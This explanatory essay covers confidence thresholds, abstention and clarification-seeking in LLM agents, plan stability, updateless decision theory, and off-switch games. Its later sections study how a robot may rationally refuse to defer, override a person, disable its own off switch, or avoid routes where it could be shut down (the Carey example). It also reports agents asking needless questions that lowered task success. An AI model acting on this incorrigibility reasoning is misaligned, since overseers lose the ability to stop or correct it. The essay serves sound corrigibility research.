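A reasoner can sometimes leave a question to someone else. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should do this. If the penalty is 1 for misreading a character and 0.1 for passing it to a person, the machine should pass on every character whose most likely reading has less than a 90% chance of being right.

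*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding such a threshold to the instructions of ordinary tests, so that the model is told to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. For a threshold t, a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This generalises the earlier example in which a wrong answer lost three points. The best strategy is then to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t.

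Without special training, models are not good at following instructions to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Gemma 27B, when it was free to decline and had no stated threshold, usually answered if its confidence was above about 39%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost only 63% as many points as a right one gained. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave its confidence too little weight. If they raised the threshold by 10 percentage points, Gemma's confidence had to be about 15 points higher for it to be just as likely to answer.

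He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt gave. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt to rescaling rewards within each question. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in half its attempts and declines to answer in the other half. A wrong answer earns −1 at a 50% threshold and −9 at a 90% threshold, while declining earns 0 at both. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs of rewards into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal at either threshold.

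The researchers therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds during training, so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate. Shrinking every reward at a given threshold by the same factor doesn't change which questions are worth answering.

As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model, Qwen3-4B, declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the threshold, but it is still overconfident. At the 90% threshold, each error loses nine points, so answers that are right 81% of the time lose about 0.9 points each on average. The model would have scored better there by declining every question.

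### Stopping to ask

An agent working for a user can also ask what the user meant. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report at every step their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent had to ask for clarification if it rated the incompleteness at 0.5 or above. In two sets of online shopping and household tasks, Matsnev removed details from half of the requests, for example by cutting a request for a black leather item down to the type of product and the price.

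Agents that reported both numbers recognised incomplete requests better than agents that reported a single confidence, but how often they asked for clarification varied widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 did so for 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 for only 11%.

Needless questions can also hurt performance. On the household tasks, DeepSeek asked about nearly all of the incomplete requests at thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.75. But judging from the figures, it also asked about roughly three quarters of the complete requests at 0.25, and only a quarter at 0.75. It completed 14% of the tasks at 0.25 and 35% at 0.75.

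Agents that reported more about their uncertainty also succeeded slightly less often. Across five models and five sets of tasks, agents succeeded 28.6% of the time when they reported one confidence figure without keeping a record of it, 27.8% when they kept a record, and 27.0% when they also rated the request. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request was complete rather than on the task. But each agent attempted each set of 100 tasks only once, so the 1.6-point drop could be due to chance. The drop on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, was larger and is harder to attribute to chance.

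### Reasons to stand firm

Changing course often uses resources. Suppose a builder is choosing between two sites, only one of which is sound. Choosing the sound site is worth 1, and moving the equipment costs 0.2. If she has started at site A, she should move only when her credence in site B rises above 60%, and once there, she should move back only if it falls below 40%. Her credence can vary between 40% and 60% without changing what she does. If she moved every time it crossed 50%, she could spend more on moving than the right site was worth.

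The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people need stable plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others. Someone who has agreed to meet a friend in Rome in May can book a flight, arrange leave and turn down other invitations. If she reconsidered the trip every morning, she would waste time and nobody could rely on her. On this view, having a plan gives her a reason not to reconsider it unless a new problem arises, such as a rail strike or a sick child.

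Richard Holton made a similar case for resolutions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). When someone offers a cigarette to a man who has resolved to give up smoking, one more may seem reasonable to him. The temptation has shifted his judgement, and he made the resolution to guard against that shift. Holton thinks it can be rational for him not to reopen the question at that moment, even though he would probably change his mind if he did. But a sound reason to change course can feel the same as a temptation. One remedy is for him to decide in advance what would count as a good reason, such as a doctor's advice, and to reconsider only if he gets one.

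Neither argument justifies an ossified prior. The builder keeps updating her credence while staying where she is, and the traveller can admit that Rome now looks less appealing than Lisbon.

A reasoner that changes its mind too easily, as sycophantic models do, can also be exploited. Suppose one argument moves its credence in a claim from 70% to 30%, and another moves it back. After the first argument, a trader gives the reasoner 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. After the second, he sells the ticket back for 70 cents. The reasoner loses 40 cents each time, and the trader can repeat this for as long as the arguments work.

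The best defence is to consider how the argument was chosen. If a salesman would have found ten good arguments for his product whether or not it was any good, hearing them is no evidence of its quality (the likelihood ratio is 1). A reasoner that can't judge this in the moment could adopt a firm rule, such as never signing a contract on the day of the sales pitch.

### Reasons to keep options open

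A reasoner should need more confidence to act when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose a town is considering a new road layout that would gain 1 if it works. If the council can test it with cones and remove them after a bad month, the loss from failure might be 0.1, and the council should go ahead if the chance of success is above 9%. If the layout requires demolishing a medieval bridge and the loss from failure would be 100, the threshold is just over 99%.

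At thresholds this high, the chance that the reasoner's whole model is wrong can determine whether it should act. Suppose the engineers' calculations make success certain, but there is a 2% chance that the calculations rest on a mistake, in which case the chance of success is only 50%. Their credence in success should then be 99%, just below the threshold.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act quickly. A doctor who suspects meningitis and waits for certainty may lose a patient whom antibiotics would have saved, so waiting is the choice she can't reverse. A reasoner should compare how much harm each possible mistake would do and how hard it would be to correct.

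### Committing before the evidence arrives

Some decision theorists think an agent should settle much more in advance than Bratman's planner does. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after every possible observation, and then sticks to it. Usually the best policy is to do what an ordinary Bayesian would do after each observation. The best policy can differ from this when someone predicts the agent's behaviour and responds to the prediction.

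In one thought experiment, a woman who reliably predicts people's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100. An updateless agent still pays at that point, while an ordinary agent refuses and so would not have received the $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

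Critics reply that a policy can only be as good as the prior behind it. A real agent's prior leaves out most of what it will later discover, especially about other agents that are also making commitments. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and the first to commit to not swerving makes the other give way. Each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, and if both commit, they crash.

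Defenders of updatelessness answer that an updateless agent can keep improving its policy as it thinks, and can adopt ordinary Bayesian updating wherever that works best. They regard a trapped prior as a fault in how an agent interprets evidence, which a good policy would avoid. But the agent still judges every policy by its original prior. If it dogmatically fears that playing slot machine B would stop all payments, being updateless doesn't help, because never playing B also looks like the best policy in advance. A limited agent could avoid much of the risk by committing only where it benefits from being predictable, as with promises, and staying free to revise everything else.

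### The off-switch game

Being open to revision can include letting someone else stop an action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to maximise a person's utility but is unsure whether an action would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +1 to the person overseeing it if the action is good and −1 if it is bad. She knows which it is and stops the robot only if the action is bad.

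| Robot's credence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever its planned action could be either good or bad. The proof resembles that of Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free evidence.

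The last row shows why overconfidence is dangerous here. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.05, and a robot is 99% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time. It expects 0.98 from acting and 0.94 from asking, so it acts. On average, it gets 0.20, but asking would have given it 0.55.

### What if the human makes mistakes?

If the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth p − e, while acting is worth 2p − 1. The robot should defer rather than act only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At 60% credence, the robot should defer even if the person is wrong almost 40% of the time, but at 99%, an error rate of 1% is enough to remove the advantage of deferring.

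Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. They show that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer only if the person never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a more general version of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that don't represent uncertainty, because a robot using one might disable its own off switch.

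In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra doubt made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth gives an example in which a small chance of miscommunication is enough to stop a robot from deferring. Rob, a robot, is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants, but if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob does better to book without asking.

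Good's theorem still holds in this case, because it covers only reasoners that learn something and then choose freely, and a robot that defers gives up the choice. If the robot could hear Alice's answer and then overrule her, listening would never lower its expected value, but she would no longer have a working off switch.

One reply is that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer shouldn't always obey it. Neth agrees that Rob's reasoning looks acceptable if his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring designers to specify exactly what people want, and a good prior over those wants may be just as hard to specify.

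### What if the human knows less than the machine?

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can do better by not always deferring to a person, even one who reasons perfectly, if the two have different information. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

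| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The possible loss from the older code is small, and the user can then take a request as a sign that the code is for version 2.0.

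If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. A machine should therefore share what it knows before asking a person to decide. Partial communication is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the best strategy less deferential.

### What if the machine's model is wrong?

In the original game, the robot assigns some probability to the human's true preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, who knows which, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to count the −50 as a gain of 54. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

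A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it rates both possible outcomes of that action above the safe option. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the action is harmful. Those cases alone reduce the average value by 2.5, and nothing the human says can make the overall average positive. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot may be unsure which outcome it faces, but it is certain that its scoring is right, so it can't learn of the mistake from an order to stop.

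Carey compares this with a robot whose program forces it to shut down on command. The human can tell it to take the safe action first and then shut down. A robot without the error earns 1 and one with it earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The shutdown rule works because the robot doesn't weigh it against its other beliefs, much as Holton's smoker refuses to reconsider his resolution.

A fixed rule has its own weakness. Carey shows that even if the faulty robot obeys every shutdown command it receives, it may avoid receiving one by taking a route on which the human has no chance to press the switch. The rule would also have to cover actions that avoid or disable the switch.
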